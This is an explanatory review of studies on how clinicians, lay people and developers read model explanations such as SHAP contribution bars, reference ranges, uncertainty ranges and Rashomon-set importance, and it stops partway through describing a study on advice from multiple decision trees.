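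In a second study, 45 healthcare workers and 51 people with diabetes used a working version online and slightly preferred the patient summary. Among the healthcare workers, 64% found the summary very easy to understand, compared with 60% for the SHAP panel, a difference of two people. More of them called the summary always useful (78%) than the SHAP panel (67%). Majorities of both groups also considered the summary the best guide to action.

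Bhattacharya and colleagues graded answers to four kinds of task as well. The table shows two of them.

| Task | Healthcare workers correct | People with diabetes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why one patient had a high predicted risk and another a low one | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Compare a patient's values with the recommended range and with other patients | 73.3% | 64.7% |

The scores for the first task are high, but most participants justified their answers by comparing values with the recommended ranges. That comparison works well for diabetes because unhealthy values and high predictions usually go together. Including a patient whose feature contributions didn't match what the ranges suggested would have distinguished participants who understood the model from those who simply knew about diabetes.

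The comparison task had the lowest scores in both groups, even though it concerned the ranges most directly. Nine of the healthcare workers who got it wrong had compared patients one by one in the first panel instead of using the summary. Others may have struggled with the charts. In the earlier interviews, five of 11 participants failed a similar task, and one asked what the peak of a distribution meant. The task combined the recommended range with the spread of other patients' values, so its scores can't show which caused the errors. The study also had no version of the dashboard without ranges.

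### Adding a range or replacing one

Better tests of normal ranges come from research on laboratory results, where there is no model to explain. *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results* describes an experiment in which adults looked for values outside the reference range in panels of results typical for someone with type 2 diabetes. One such value was an HbA1c of 8.4%, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. Only 51% of the 1,817 participants recognised it as out of range, according to the systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*.

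Lay readers can therefore miss an abnormal value even when the range is on the page. *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* points out that a standard range shows only where normal ends, so readers who notice an abnormal value may not know how worried to be. A review of 18 articles, *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, concludes that numbers with reference ranges are not enough for patients, and that number lines with coloured blocks and labels work better.

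The choice of range also matters. *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges* tested this with 6,776 people, who imagined managing type 2 diabetes and saw an HbA1c of either 6.2% or 8.2%. They saw the result with the standard range of 4.5% to 5.7%, a goal range of 6.5% to 7.5%, or both. A result of 6.2% is above the standard range but below the goal range, so it does not indicate poor control for this patient. People understood this result best, and reacted less negatively, when they saw only the goal range, and showing both ranges was less effective. For 8.2%, which is above both ranges, the goal range made no difference to understanding.

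In a survey described in Internal Medicine Iowa's *Providers prefer delivering a fuller picture* (2019), 71% of 327 primary care physicians wanted patients to see the goal range in addition to the standard one, which was the display that had worked less well. The physicians may have had good reasons to want complete reports for patients, but their answers show that clinicians' preferences are an unreliable guide to what readers will understand.

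Printing the clinic's usual range next to the normal range in the invented heart patient's display would let readers see why a normal heart rate raised the prediction. But it would also give every measurement two ranges, and the HbA1c experiment suggests that a second range can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen one. Clinicians may cope with two ranges better than the public, though nobody seems to have tested this.

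### Where the uncertainty comes from

For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac critical-care clinicians at a children's hospital. The researchers concluded that each patient in such a unit has their own baseline, and that alerts based on a standard baseline are of little use for chronic conditions.

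The interviews were mainly about uncertainty in a model's output, so the range was closer to a prediction interval than a feature-level range. The model estimated the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. Participants saw three sketches of its risk score over time, which showed uncertainty as a band, marks of varying size, or fading colour.

Clinicians' trust in a prediction was low whatever its uncertainty, although Harrigan and colleagues had expected trust to fall as uncertainty rose. All five clinicians stressed that they needed to know which measurements had changed the risk or made it less certain. They were used to gaps in the data, and four said they paid less attention to a model when they knew of a problem with data collection, such as a sensor that had fallen off. A nurse can't tell from a wide uncertainty band alone whether to reattach a sensor or worry about the patient.

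All five said they would check on a patient whose predicted risk was rising, no matter how wide the uncertainty interval around the score was.

The conclusion that seeing the sources of uncertainty matters more than seeing its size rests on comments from five clinicians. None of the three sketches identified the sources, so the study could not compare displays with and without them. It did find a difference between what clinicians liked and what made them think. All five initially preferred the band, but when they discussed treatment while looking at it, they talked mostly about the score. The marks of varying size, which two of them found unintuitive, prompted all five to discuss the uncertainty as well.

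### Use and satisfaction without a test

A hospital in Taiwan put an explanation tool into wide use without anyone checking whether people read it correctly. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses for six months before and six months after the hospital introduced an AI system for planning shifts. The nurses had an hour of training, which included how to interpret SHAP. Afterwards, 82 of them (53%) viewed the SHAP explanations at least once per scheduling cycle, and 122 (78%) said the explanations helped them understand their shifts. At least 40 of the nurses who said the explanations helped therefore viewed them less than once per cycle.

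Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were also more satisfied (r = 0.456), a correlation that accounts for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations. The schedules had also improved, which gave nurses good reason to be more satisfied even if they understood none of the bars in the explanations. Errors fell from 18.3% to 4.8%, and the least experienced nurses' share of night shifts dropped from 42% to 27%, close to their share of the staff.

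The researchers say that they measured viewing, not comprehension. The bars were also easy to misinterpret. SHAP explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on, but a separate program drew up the schedule from those predictions, staffing rules and everyone's preferences. A nurse might have been given a Saturday night mainly because the ward needed her skills, and no bar for her fatigue or overtime would have shown that. One manager attributed a drop in complaints to being able to show the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. Fewer complaints could mean that nurses understood the reasons, or that they found it hard to dispute a chart.

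Most recent studies of clinicians also rely on ratings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for predictions that patients would deteriorate. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants rated their understanding of contribution-based explanations at 0.88, compared with about 0.67 for both counterfactuals and rules. None of the questions tested whether they had understood the explanations correctly. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study in which clinicians often misjudged their own comprehension.

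In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) asked questions with right answers, but kept only five participants after excluding five others for suspect responses. The remaining five all had healthcare backgrounds. Using a dashboard that explained predictions of heart disease, they were asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, but all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model across all patients. Two were also unsure whether "average of population", apparently the baseline from which the dashboard's bars start, counted as an answer. With a chat assistant that answered only about the patient in question, four of the five named the right feature for a different patient.

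Participants in that study suggested putting reference ranges and clinical units beside the inputs. One noted that doctors in Estonia measure cholesterol in mmol/L, while the tool used mg/dl, so they would have to convert each figure to interpret it. A reference range therefore helps only if it uses units the reader knows. Adding ranges would not have prevented the mistake all five participants made, which was to look at the wrong chart.

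No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether clinicians understand contribution bars better with normal ranges beside them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists a study with a suitable measure, which scored misunderstanding as the gap between each feature's importance to the model and the importance people thought it had after seeing the explanation. A new study could use patients like the invented one and show half of the clinicians the bars alone and the other half the bars with normal ranges. If the ranges mislead, the clinicians who see them will overrate potassium's importance to the model and underrate that of heart rate.

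## Uncertainty ranges on feature contributions in a wine-rating study

Harrigan and colleagues interviewed critical-care clinicians, who wanted to know which measurements had made a risk score uncertain. A range around each contribution can show this, because an unreliable measurement gives its bar a wide range. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested such ranges on people deciding whether a winery should sell a wine. The ranges slowed people down without detectably improving their decisions. Another display, which shrank the bars of features with unreliable measurements, did better, but the study's design favoured it.

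### From an uncertain reading to a range around a bar

In an invented example, a model scores wines from 0 to 100, the average score is 50, and only wines above 50 go on sale. A linear explanation adds 1.5 points for each extra percentage point of alcohol. One wine has 1 percentage point more alcohol than average, so alcohol contributes +1.5 points to its score. But the alcohol reading could be off by 1.0 percentage point in either direction.

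Wang and colleagues propagate this error by repeated sampling. The software draws a random error, adds it to the reading and recalculates the contribution. If the reading rises by 0.4, the contribution becomes +2.1, and if it falls by 0.6, the contribution becomes +0.6. After many draws, the middle 90% of the results forms the range, which here runs from 0 to +3.0. In symbols,

contribution with its range = w × (x ± ε)

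where x is the reading (here counted from the average), ε is its possible error and w is the feature's weight in LIME's linear formula. For a formula this simple, multiplying 1.0 by 1.5 gives the same ±1.5 as the sampling. Sampling matters more when the explanation isn't linear, because the range can then extend further on one side than the other.

Only a better measurement would narrow this range. The range therefore differs from Slack and colleagues' credible intervals, which shrink as the software tries more altered cases, and from the variation between repeated runs or models.

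The same wine has an uncertain reading for volatile acidity, which the study called "vinegar taint". Suppose this gives its contribution a range of ±1.0. If the two errors are independent, they combine as a sum of squares:

√(1.5² + 1.0²) = √3.25 ≈ 1.8

Adding the ranges directly gives 2.5, which is too wide because the two errors are unlikely to both be large and push the score the same way. If this wine's score is 52, the correct range is 50.2 to 53.8, which is above the threshold, while direct addition gives 49.5 to 54.5, which crosses the threshold and leaves the decision uncertain. The sum of squares would be wrong if one faulty instrument had taken both readings, because the errors could then add up to the full 2.5 or partly cancel.

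### Shrinking the bars of uncertain features

Wang and colleagues' alternative, suppression, makes the explanation depend less on uncertain readings. It adds a penalty when LIME fits its linear formula:

minimise Σ c(x) × (f(x) − g(x))² + λ Σ (σᵢwᵢ)²

f is the model, g is the linear formula, and c(x) gives more importance to similar cases. σᵢ is the uncertainty in the reading of feature i, wᵢ is the feature's weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature measured without error has a σᵢ of zero, so the penalty doesn't affect it directly.

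Suppose a model gives alcohol a weight of 2.0 and sulphates a weight of 0.5, on a common scale, and their correlation is 0.6 in the nearby cases. If λσ² for alcohol is 0.64, the best weights become 1.0 for alcohol and 1.1 for sulphates. Sulphates gain weight because they can partly stand in for alcohol. If the two were uncorrelated, alcohol's weight would fall to about 1.2 and sulphates' weight would stay at 0.5.

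The model still gives alcohol a weight of 2.0 and sulphates a quarter of that, but a reader of the suppressed bars would think that sulphates matter slightly more than alcohol.

The table shows the effect of suppression on one of the study's wines. The last row is the average score of 50 plus the bars.

| Feature | Plain bars | Suppressed bars |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (reading ±1.0%) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
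| Vinegar taint (reading ±0.2 g/L) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Score | 52.3 | 52.6 |

The displayed score rose slightly although the wine and the model were the same.

A developer could avoid this mismatch by applying the penalty during training, so that the model itself relies less on uncertain readings. Wang and colleagues tried this in simulations, and it produced bars similar to the suppressed ones. In the user studies, they suppressed only the explanation, to keep the underlying model the same for every display.

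They argue that suppressed explanations can be more faithful to the model when readings are noisy. Their measure compares the explanation's output for a noisy reading with the model's prediction for the original reading, so it rewards explanations that barely respond to changes in the reading. But the model does respond to such changes, so if a second test found much less alcohol in the wine, the model's score could change a good deal while the suppressed explanation hardly changed.

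### The wine inspector's task

Wang and colleagues first drew the ranges as violin plots, whose thickness shows how likely each value is. In an online pilot, many lay people had trouble learning to read these plots well enough to pass a comprehension test. The main study therefore used simple contribution bars and gave each range as a plus-or-minus number in a table, so its results are about ranges shown as numbers. But in pilots with people screened for their ability to read graphs, those who saw violin plots trusted the system more than those who saw plain bars.

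Participants played the role of quality inspectors. For each wine, they saw five chemical readings and the system's score, then accepted or rejected the wine, estimated its true score and gave a plus-or-minus range for that estimate. Only the alcohol and vinegar taint readings were uncertain. The researchers chose borderline wines, with system scores about two points from the acceptance threshold on average.

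The study used five displays: no bars, plain bars, bars with ranges, suppressed bars, and suppressed bars with their smaller ranges. All five showed the uncertainty of the readings and of the total score, so the study tested what people gain from ranges on the bars when they already know the readings and the score are uncertain.

The researchers interviewed 12 people from a university, who thought aloud while using three of the displays. In the online study, 270 people started the survey, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished, and 131 remained in the analysis. Each used two displays, with 15 wines per display, so about 52 people used each display if the researchers assigned them evenly. Nearly half of those who started did not pass the quiz and finish, so the results describe lay people who had shown they could follow the instructions.

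### Slower decisions, but no better ones

| Measure | Plain bars | Bars with ranges | Suppressed bars | Suppressed bars with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) | 1.35 | no clear difference | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence (same scale) | 1.22 | no clear difference | 1.74 | no clear difference |

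"No clear difference" means no significant difference from plain bars. When ordinary bars had ranges, people took 3.0 seconds longer per wine, or about 20%, and their correctness, trust and confidence did not change significantly. Suppressed bars without ranges significantly raised all three. When ranges were added to suppressed bars, trust still rose, but the gain in correct decisions was no longer significant.

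Wang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001. With that threshold and about 52 people per display, they could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the ranges.

The researchers also conclude that ranges improved people's understanding of the system. Their evidence comes from the interviews, since the online study scored decisions and did not test understanding afterwards. One interviewee had thought the score's uncertainty of ±1.9 was a random guess until they saw from the ranges on the bars where it came from. That interviewee's understanding did improve, but 12 interviewees are too few to tell how common this is.

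The researchers also measured how well participants tolerated uncertainty, using statements such as "The smallest doubt can stop me from acting", and divided them at the median. When the bars had ranges, the more tolerant half gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant half. With plain bars, the less tolerant half rated their confidence at 0.64, compared with 1.81 for the more tolerant half. Less tolerant participants who saw suppressed bars rated theirs at 1.86.

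Wang and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, and each comparison involves only a few dozen people. They suggest that less tolerant people trust a system less once they can see its uncertainty. But moving away from an uncertain score isn't necessarily a mistake, and the system's scores differed from the true ratings by a median of 4.0 points.

### How interviewees misread the ranges

The ranges on the bars break down the uncertainty already given for the total score. Some interviewees thought they were additional uncertainty. One raised her own plus-or-minus figure because, "apart from" the score's ±1.9, the contributions were uncertain too. For the invented wine, a reader who added all the numbers would get 1.8 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 4.3, more than twice the correct uncertainty of 1.8.

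Another interviewee used a range to defend what she already believed. She had learned that low vinegar taint improves a wine, so she expected a positive contribution, but the display showed −0.1 with a range of ±1.0. She took the top of the range and raised her estimate of the wine's score by a full point, though she miscalculated the new contribution as 1.1 instead of +0.9. If the error follows a bell curve, the true contribution had about a 43% chance of being positive, so she was right that the sign was uncertain. But it had only a 5% chance of being above +0.9, and the same chance of being below −1.1.

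Two others did the reverse and subtracted the whole range for alcohol, to be safe. That may suit an inspector who mainly worries about selling bad wine, but it gives a poor estimate of the score.

A fifth interviewee noticed that the ranges on the bars did not add up to the range on the score and needed an explanation of the sum of squares. The researchers then added the rule and an example to the pages of the online study. On one page, the example combined 2.8 and 0.9 into 3.1, although the rule gives 2.9, which could have confused participants who checked the arithmetic.

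### Suppression when the system is always right

Wang and colleagues recommend showing the uncertainty of contributions once suppression has made it small, because large ranges may worry people and slow them down. The study supports this weakly, because the researchers used only wines that the system scored on the correct side of 50. Anyone who always followed the system would have got all 15 decisions right, so trusting it too much could not lead to a wrong decision.

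The rate of correct decisions therefore mostly measured how often people agreed with the system, which was 84% of the time with plain bars and 93% with suppressed bars. The table shows what would happen if the system were sometimes wrong and people followed its wrong scores as often as its right ones.

| System right, out of 15 | Correct decisions: plain bars | Correct decisions: suppressed bars | System errors caught: plain bars | System errors caught: suppressed bars |
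|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.6 | 13.9 | none to catch | none to catch |
| 12 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 0.5 of 3 | 0.2 of 3 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 1.0 of 6 | 0.4 of 6 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 1.4 of 9 | 0.7 of 9 |

Suppression would still lead to more correct decisions as long as the system was right more than half the time, but people would catch fewer than half as many of its errors. Real borderline wines would probably fall in the lower rows. If the system's errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 4.0 points, a score two points from the threshold would be on the correct side only about 63% of the time.

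People might reject wrong scores more often than this calculation assumes, but Wang and colleagues predict that suppressed explanations would lead people to trust wrong predictions. They left testing this to later work.

Suppression also reduced the displayed uncertainty of the total score, although the model's prediction had not become more certain. One interviewee said the smaller uncertainty made her more confident. Another said of the suppressed display, "I don't really have to pay attention" to the uncertainty of the readings. In the online study, the plus-or-minus figures people gave averaged 1.21 times the system's original one with plain bars and 0.97 times with suppressed bars.

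The original range was probably already too narrow. Participants learned in the tutorial that a plus-or-minus number marked a range with a 90% chance of containing the actual value. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the number for the total score is between 1.6 and 3.1, but the system missed the true rating by more than 4.0 points for half of the wines. The range accounted for errors in measuring the wine but not for the model's errors, so it could not have worked as a prediction interval. Suppression led people to give even narrower ranges.

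The instructions may have strengthened the effect. Participants were told to base their decisions on the suppressed version, and they saw the original only when they moved the mouse over it. Wang and colleagues recommend that designers make the original explanation the main one and the suppressed version a supplement. This represents the model more faithfully, but they didn't test it.

### Ranges from a model's past record

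A range around a feature's contribution can also reflect how well past cases support the model's probabilities. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) computes such ranges for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

The method sets aside some patients whose diagnosis is known and uses them to fit a curve that turns the model's scores into realistic probabilities. For each new patient it fits the curve twice, adding the patient to the data once as non-diabetic and once as diabetic. The two curves give a lower probability p₀ and an upper probability p₁. The gap between them is wide when a single extra patient makes a big difference to the curve. The method then merges the two into one estimate:

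p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

For example, 0.50 and 0.75 give 0.60. To find the contribution of blood pressure, the method replaces the patient's value with several others, leaves the other features alone and calculates the probabilities again. It then subtracts the new averages from the original estimate:

contribution = p − average new estimate

range = from p − average new p₁ to p − average new p₀

Suppose the new estimates average 0.62, the lower probabilities 0.56 and the upper ones 0.72. Blood pressure then contributes −0.02, with a range from −0.12 to +0.04. The range includes zero, so it is unclear whether this patient's blood pressure lowered the prediction. Löfström and colleagues show a similar real case, where the estimated probability of diabetes was about 0.6. Glucose contributed about +0.11, but the range for blood pressure included zero.

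A more accurate blood-pressure monitor would narrow the range in Wang and colleagues' method but not the range here, because this method takes the patient's readings as correct. Data from more past patients might narrow this range. It also leaves out the uncertainty of the original prediction, because the method subtracts from the single figure of 0.60. The chart shows that uncertainty, from 0.50 to 0.75, elsewhere.

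Each bar also has a condition, such as glucose above 106.5, so one row can contain both a value range and a contribution range. The conditions confused LIME's users even without contribution ranges.

*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) drops the conditions and does most of the computation in advance, which cuts the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds. However, when the model predicts a quantity such as a price, the bars keep the same proportions for every case, so they can't show why one case differs from another. The researchers consider the method clearly less valuable for these predictions.

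The experiments in the original paper measure how stable the explanations are on 25 datasets and involve no human readers. The documentation for the software, calibrated-explanations, also lists a 2023 thesis that includes user studies.

### Two meanings of "uncertainty"

Even experienced users can misunderstand what a range refers to. One of the five machine-learning experts who tested *FINCH* in 2025 misread the band around a curve of the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. The band showed how widely the predictions for individual cases spread around that average, not how unsure the model was about one prediction.

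Suppose the curve shows bicycle rentals by hour, and the model predicts 500 rentals at 8 a.m. on working days and 100 at weekends. The average falls between the two, and the band is wide because they differ, even if the model's prediction for next Monday is almost certain. A reader who thought the band showed uncertainty about Monday's prediction would distrust that prediction needlessly.

All five experts eventually understood the band, with an interviewer present, and three used the uncertainty view or the comparison with real outcomes to check their results. They also asked for units beside the numbers and a more precise legend. Although the band describes predictions rather than contributions, a contribution range labelled only "uncertainty" could have even more meanings, including measurement error, too few past cases or too few samples. If experts need help to tell two meanings apart,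 lay readers probably need a label that names the source, such as "range due to measurement error".

### Newer methods and user tests

Researchers are still proposing new ways to compute contribution ranges, and they test them mainly on data. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents a method that chooses its altered cases more carefully and gets narrower 90% credible intervals than older methods. For text, the thickness of a border around each word shows the uncertainty. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines which important features stay important when SHAP contributions become intervals. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI*, a literature review, reports that research on communicating even a single source of uncertainty to users is at an early stage, and cites Wang and colleagues as an example.

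No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared contribution bars with and without uncertainty ranges. The nearest studies tested other displays. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people online to judge systems that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures, and the other also saw a map of the whole dataset with uncertain images marked. The map used "uncertain" both for images the system was unsure about and for images that someone could easily alter to trick it.

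In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells. They first saw an uncertainty score, then an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. In two of the three categories of question, the explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues could not look for this pattern in their study. Results in the third category were mixed, and the experts whose confidence rose there said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. An expert may be right to find such a match reassuring, but the interviewee who raised her wine score also felt surer because a range matched what she already believed.

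## Contribution ranges across repeated runs and equally good models

Noisy measurements are one source of uncertainty in a contribution, but contributions can also change when the measurements, the model and the prediction all stay the same. Hwang and colleagues documented two runs of SHAP that gave entirely different top three reasons for refusing Alice's loan application. A range over repeated runs shows how far each contribution moved. A range over several equally good models may look the same on a screen, but it shows how much each contribution depends on the choice of model.

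### Five explanations of one refusal

"Alice" is one of 988 applicants in German Credit, a public dataset. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on this prediction five times and reported the runs together. Contributions in the table are in percentage points of predicted risk.

| Feature | Median contribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
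|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account status | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Each of these features raised the predicted risk in all five runs, so only their order is in doubt. The median contributions of savings and checking account status differ by half a point, but each range is about four points wide, so a small change in either contribution can swap their ranks.

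The range for existing credit lines, 0.4 to 8.4, is misleading on its own. The median equals the lowest value, so at least three of the five runs gave about 0.4, and only one run put the feature in the top three. A reader who sees only a line spanning the range will probably guess that a typical value is somewhere in the middle.

Another run of SHAP could return a value outside these ranges. If the runs are independent, a sixth result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a one in three chance of being the lowest or highest and falling outside the range of the first five.

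Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice is an extreme case because she has no stable features, while the median applicant in the dataset has three.

### Variation from sampling and from retraining

SHAP fills in unrevealed features from a sample of other people, often 100, so a new sample gives slightly different bars. Training a model also involves random choices, so retraining can produce a model that is about as accurate but uses the features differently.

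Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of disagreement by varying one at a time. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small datasets, which were German Credit and a diabetes prediction dataset with medical records from 392 women. Sampling generally caused more on the large ones, which cover the incomes of 45,960 people in Virginia and loan defaults among 45,000 borrowers. This fits the idea that a small dataset allows a wider range of models.

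The paper plots the effect of retraining without summarizing it in one number, but it gives numbers for the effect of sampling. For the type of neural network that assessed Alice, two SHAP runs on the same prediction had different top three features in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on the diabetes data, 24% on the income data and 49% on the loan-default data. The most important feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data, but in 42.9% on the loan-default data.

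The contribution amounts changed little compared with the rankings. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall change in contributions between runs, almost no pair of runs exceeded their benchmark for random variation. The same explanations can therefore look stable on a chart of amounts but unstable in a ranked list.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, as Alice's 94% prediction shows. On the loan-default data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain ones.

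Increasing the sample from 100 people to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons with a different top three from 49% to 19% on the loan-default data. A shortcut called K-means uses a fixed number of representative cases instead of a random sample, and its results hardly change between runs. But for a decision tree on the loan-default data, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different top three from an explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples. The range over repeated K-means runs would be very narrow only because the software makes nearly the same approximation every time.

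### The range over all good models

Retraining produces a handful of alternative models. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the lowest achievable. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, define the set as

R = { f : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε }

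where the loss measures a model's error and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong in 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in at most 11% belongs to the set.

Model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici introduced in 2019, is the range of a feature's importance over this set:

model class reliance of feature j = [ min Iⱼ(f), max Iⱼ(f) ] over all f in R

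Iⱼ(f) is the importance of feature j to model f across the whole dataset, for example the average size of its SHAP contributions. The range therefore describes how much the models rely on the feature overall, and Alice could not use it to find out what counted against her. If the range starts at zero, at least one good model does not use the feature, but if it starts well above zero, every good model relies on it. A larger tolerance includes more models, so it can widen the range but never narrow it.

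Suppose a housing dataset records floor area twice, once from the land registry and once from the seller's advertisement, and the two figures are nearly identical. A model can use either figure or split the weight between them and make almost the same predictions. Suppose we measure importance in thousands of euros, and the two figures' importances always add up to 10.

| Good model | Importance of registry figure | Importance of advertised figure | Total |
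|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the registry | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Uses both equally | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Uses only the advertisement | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The two floor-area figures each have an importance range of 0 to 10, but whenever one importance is 0, the other is 10. Someone who sees only the ranges may wrongly conclude from the lower ends that a good model could ignore floor area altogether, or from the upper ends that floor area could matter by as much as 20. The "reasonable ranges" for sales forecasts had a similar problem, since each range was valid only while the other features stayed the same.

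An analyst can avoid this by treating the two figures as one feature, whose range is then 10 to 10. The analyst can also draw a scatter plot with a dot for each model and an axis for each feature's importance. The dots for these models would lie on a diagonal line, showing that one feature's importance falls as the other's rises, which two separate range bars cannot show.

### What the Rashomon importance distribution adds

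Small changes in the data can also change model class reliance a great deal. Donnelly and colleagues took a dataset of 124 cases and created 500 new versions by sampling the cases with replacement. Across these versions, the number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. The importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one version, which suggests that a good model could do without it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model needs it.

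Their alternative, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the resampled datasets:

RIDⱼ(k) = average over datasets of (good models with Iⱼ ≤ k) / (all good models)

Suppose one version of the housing data has four good models, in which the importance of the registry figure is 0, 2, 9 and 10, and another version has two, in which it is 9 and 10. The share of models with an importance of at most 5 is 50% in the first version and 0% in the second. RID(5) is the average of these shares, 25%, with each version counting equally however many good models it has. Repeating the calculation for other values of k gives the whole distribution, from which an analyst can report an average or the middle half of the values.

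A distribution shows where most of the values lie, which a plain range does not. It would distinguish a feature that nearly always matters from one that matters in only a few unusual models. But it still describes one feature at a time, so a reader could pair values from the two floor-area distributions that no single model produces. It also counts models, and a feature isn't more important in the world just because many similar models use it. Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a search for genes linked to HIV levels. These tests show its value to scientists, but not whether lay readers could interpret it.

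### Developers who became less sure

The closest evidence on readers comes from people who build models. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed seven machine-learning developers as they examined a model that predicted either people's incomes or their risk of death. In a first notebook, they saw the usual SHAP ranking, which orders features by the average size of their contributions, along with detailed plots of the contributions. A second notebook added three more rankings:

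- By range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest contribution to any person's prediction.
- By typical range, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles.
- By how often a feature was among a person's top three.

All four rankings described the same SHAP contributions from the same model, so they varied for a different reason than Alice's explanations did. The "range" here is a spread across people and does not express uncertainty.

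After each notebook, the developers said what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside machine learning, and how they would debug it. Five of the seven looked into features whose ranks differed between rankings. Three also looked for features that ranked high in every ranking, and became more confident about those. In general, though, the extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is".

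Some of this lost confidence was justified. A developer who had called capital gain one of the main influences on the model was right to become less certain, because capital gain ranked third by average contribution to predicted income but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. The number of hours worked had a smaller average contribution but was in the top three for 34%. One participant correctly attributed capital gain's high average to a few extreme cases.

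Other participants seem to have been confused. One called the four plots "kind of equivalent" and did not know which to trust. But the rankings measured different things, so they could differ and all be correct, just as a mean and a median can.

The interviews can't show which reaction was more common, because the questions had no scored answers. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so participants may have become more cautious just from thinking about the model for longer. A test with right answers could show whether the ranges corrected overconfidence or caused confusion. After seeing her five runs, Alice should be less sure that savings was the main reason for the refusal, but no less sure that the model rated her a bad risk. If her confidence in both fell equally, the ranges would have confused her.

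Participants also worried about how long it takes to compare several rankings. If people who use SHAP at work hesitate to spend that time, a loan applicant may not spend it either, though the applicant has more at stake.

### How people react when models disagree

Several experiments have shown lay people conflicting advice, but the predictions disagreed as well as the explanations. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people online to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. A model classified each review and got eight wrong. One group saw the model's prediction and the words that supported it. Another group saw the same information, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words.

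People who saw the second model followed the first one's wrong verdicts significantly less often, and they reported less trust in the AI. The extra information alone doesn't explain this, because another group saw words for and against a single model's verdict and still followed its wrong verdicts more often than the group with two models.

Accuracy did not fall significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that people were not simply rejecting good advice too. But with about 45 people per group, the study could easily have missed the loss in accuracy that indiscriminate rejection would cause. If people had agreed with the first model 20 percentage points less often on every review, whether it was right or wrong, they would have gained 1.6 correct answers on its eight wrong verdicts and lost 2.4 on its 12 right ones. The net loss would have been 0.8 correct answers out of 20, or four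 percentage points.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 online workers advice from one, three or five decision trees. The trees came from a Rashomon set, and each was right in exactly 70% of the test cases. A language model turned each tree's top three SHAP features into a short written explanation. The tasks were to predict income, reoffending and interest in a second date.

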